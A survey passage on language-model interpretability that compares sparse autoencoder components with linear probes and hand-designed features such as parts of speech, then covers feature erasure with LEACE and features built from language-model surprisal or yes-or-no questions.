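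Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a real language model, and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few components, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. Good scores on these tests are evidently not enough to show that an SAE has found a model's real features. But "random" is a little misleading for one of the versions, which kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. Such a direction can still learn a good deal, because training can bring it to a similarity of 0.6 with another direction.

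Known linguistic features allow a similar test on real models. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) checked whether SAEs trained on sentence vectors recovered known pairings of a word and a grammatical position, such as *actor* as the subject. Ordinary TopK SAEs reconstructed the vectors well, but their components matched these pairings less closely than the components of SAEs whose training included the pairings.

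### Do SAE components match parts of speech?

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on a traditional linguistic category. They ran the English GUM corpus, which has about 252,000 tokens hand-labelled with 17 parts of speech, through Llama-3-8B and its 131,072-component SAE at layer 30. For each part of speech, they trained a linear probe on the components and ranked them by weight. They then counted how many of the top-ranked components it took for 95% of the words with that label to activate at least one.

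No part of speech corresponded to just one component. The 17 groups contained 498 different components, and 12% belonged to more than one group. The groups also responded to many of the wrong words. On new text, most groups were active on at least 95% of the words they were supposed to cover. But Bondielli and colleagues' measure of how exclusive the groups are averaged only 0.27, where 1 is perfect and 0.06 is chance. Roughly, a noun activates the noun group and two or three of the other 16.

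The next table compares probes that choose among all 17 labels. Macro F1 averages the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE components at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The model's own vector at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word vectors before the first layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The paper's text gives the first macro F1 as 0.97, but 0.78 is consistent with the gap the paper reports between this probe and a control with random labels.

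The SAE probe makes about 50% more errors than the probe on the model's own vector. It also does no better than a probe on the initial word vectors, which contain no information about the surrounding sentence. The selected components may therefore mostly identify particular words. Bondielli and colleagues similarly warn that a few components for specific words would be enough to identify a category with few members, such as determiners. They studied one SAE at one layer and did not test whether the model uses the components.

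*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes work that used sentence pairs differing in one respect to match SAE components to linguistic phenomena at six levels, from phonetics to pragmatics. Editing specific components changed the model's output. This method can find components related to a phenomenon a linguist has chosen, but it doesn't show that most components have a linguistic description. Solinsky and Pakhomov compare the components to symbols in an "alien" language, and interpret each one by what activates it and how it changes the model's output.

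### SAEs against plain probes

If SAE components were the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on them should need fewer examples than one trained on the raw vector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a headline ran on the front page. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 components whose average activity differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw vectors from Gemma-2-9B.

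The researchers used validation data rather than test scores to pick the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong.

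The result depends on how strong the baseline methods are. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token and the standard methods could not, they won on 19.6%. This dropped to 8.7% when the standard methods could use every token too. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so they rest on very few cases, although the paper mentions 60 datasets for this comparison.

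Plain probes also outperform SAEs when the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial vectors, logistic regression detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. For steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a chosen language, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a score of 84.5 for directions computed directly from the model's vectors and 42.3 for directions computed from SAE components, though the two methods edited different layers.

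Kantamneni and colleagues' examples show a weakness and a strength of the components. One component detected the phrase *living room* almost perfectly in English, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. Another responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that are labelled correct in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. A vote among three language models differed from CoLA's labels on 25% of a sample of sentences, and on those sentences this component matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. However, logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences.

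A plain probe is usually better than an SAE at detecting a feature that someone can already compute. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts instead. Hand-designed features could help by showing which SAE components only track sentence length or punctuation.

### Why auditors still need designed features

A subset relation might justify leaving designed features out of a classifier, at least when there are plenty of training examples.

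Hand-designed features can still be useful for checking a classifier, even if the model already contains the same information. Suppose a school wants to know whether an essay-scoring model favours long essays. It can compare the model's scores for long and short essays that human graders gave the same mark. This requires a word count, which a simple rule can compute exactly without access to the model's internals. A probe could estimate the count from the model's vector, but someone would first have to count the words in the probe's training essays. The rule also stays the same when the school replaces the model, so the school can use it to compare the old scorer with the new one.

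In one dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. An SAE component separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers could also find this pattern from logistic regression, which responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. A tally of each text's final character would have revealed the problem without any language model.

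### Removing known features and studying the rest

If a vector contains the designed features, researchers can subtract them and examine what remains. LEACE, the linear erasure method described earlier, makes this practical for a whole set of features:

1. Compute the features for a large collection of texts and erase them from the model's vectors.
2. Check on new texts that a fresh linear probe can no longer recover them.
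3. Train a classifier for the task on what remains, and compare it with classifiers trained on the original vectors and on vectors from which shuffled features have been erased.
4. Study the remainder by reading the texts with the most extreme values, or by training an SAE on it.

Erasing 108 numerical features removes at most 108 of BERT-base's 768 dimensions. The method removes only the directions that vary together with the features, and each feature contributes at most one. At least 660 dimensions remain, and more if some features are linear combinations of others. Those 660 are 86% of the dimensions, but they may hold less than 86% of the information, because the erased directions could be the ones that matter most for the task.

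A linear subset relation would make the result especially easy to interpret. Let φ be the vector, F the features and φ′ the vector after erasure. If F is an exact linear function of φ, the share of a label's variation that a linear regression explains splits cleanly:

R²(φ) = R²(F) + R²(φ′)

This holds because φ′ is uncorrelated with F and a linear function can reconstruct φ from F and φ′. If the vector explains 50% of the variation in essay grades and the features explain 30%, the remainder must explain 20%. When probes recover the features imperfectly, the two parts no longer add up exactly to the vector's total.

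The split is still only approximate. Erasing the features also removes information correlated with them. If essays on one topic tend to have longer sentences, erasing sentence length also removes some information about topic, so the remainder's 20% is a low estimate of what the model's other information could explain. The error can also go the other way, because the remainder can still contain traces of the features that only a nonlinear function can read.

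### Building new features with language models

Researchers can use models to compute new features instead of searching a model for named ones. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) does this for the readability of computer code. Its readability model is a linear regression on 11 features. Four are traditional counts and lengths, such as operators per line and the length of the longest line. Two use embeddings, and one of these two features measures how widely the meanings of the names in a program are spread. The other five measure how well a small language model predicts parts of the code.

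These five features are based on surprisal. A token's surprisal, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives it after reading the earlier tokens. Wang and Barr add up surprisal over one kind of code element, such as the values assigned to variables, and usually divide by the element's length in bytes. One feature compares the surprisal of short names after 32 and after 256 tokens of earlier code. A large drop means a reader has to look far back to understand what a name like *p* refers to.

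The model was tested on six datasets with a total of 1,100 pieces of code that people had rated. When it trained on five datasets and predicted the ratings in the sixth, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.638 with the human ratings. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much larger model asked for ratings directly, averaged 0.537, and an older formula with three hand-designed features averaged 0.528.

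About 40% of the lead comes from one dataset of 17 programs, which Wang and Barr labelled themselves while developing the method. On the five public datasets, the new model averages 0.59, the old formula 0.53 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.49. At least one competitor beat the new model on each of those five, but no single competitor did so on all five. Wang and Barr also chose the 11 features using all six datasets, so the test on a held-out dataset is not entirely independent.

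A second test avoided that problem. The researchers made code from well-known projects worse in 13 ways, for example by removing comments or shortening names, and checked whether the predicted readability fell. The table shows how often it fell and the effect of removing each family of features.

| Features | Average correlation with ratings | Worse Java code scored lower | Worse Python code scored lower |
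|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.638 | 93.8% | 87.6% |
| Without the 4 traditional features | 0.475 | 88.3% | 82.1% |
| Without the 2 embedding features | 0.596 | 95.2% | 86.7% |
| Without the 5 surprisal features | 0.545 | 73.5% | 72.9% |

Traditional counts contribute most to agreement with human ratings, and surprisal contributes most to detecting damaged code. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the regression on the damaged code, at 95.5% for Java and 92.7% for Python, but it can't show how much each property of the code affected its rating. The regression gives each of its 11 features a weight, and every weight kept the same sign across 15 combinations of underlying models. However, while the regression can show that a language model assigns high surprisal to a program's names, the reason is as hard to trace as before.

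A more flexible approach defines features as questions. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) asks a language model a list of yes-or-no questions about a text and records each answer as 1 or 0. The resulting vectors predicted people's brain activity significantly better than an established interpretable method did, using very few questions.

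*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) also generates the questions automatically and trains a cheaper model to answer them. Its worked example asks whether the text *Apple is a technology company* is about AI, sports or food, and records the answers as (1, 0, 0). The text doesn't mention AI, so the first answer is debatable. A question makes a feature readable, but the feature's value is still one model's judgement. Such features can't serve as test cases the way a noun count can unless people check the answers.

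Long lists of questions are also hard to read. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) groups specific questions under general ones, so a person can start with a few. When the number of questions was limited, the general ones gave better vectors than randomly chosen specific ones.

### If the subset claim is false

The subset relation could hold for only some features, and the consequences depend on how it fails for the others. If a feature is present in the model but a linear function can't compute it, an SAE or linear probe that misses the feature may be working correctly. Linear erasure could also leave the feature in place, and adding it to a simple classifier could still improve predictions.

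If a feature is absent, as with the length of an essay that continues past BERT's 512-token limit, the model cannot use it, but its output may still correlate with it through other cues. For example, patients who pause often may also choose simpler words, so a model that reads only transcripts could give them higher scores. An auditor would find a real link between pauses and scores, and designed features would still describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a search for pauses inside the model would find only correlated cues such as word choice.
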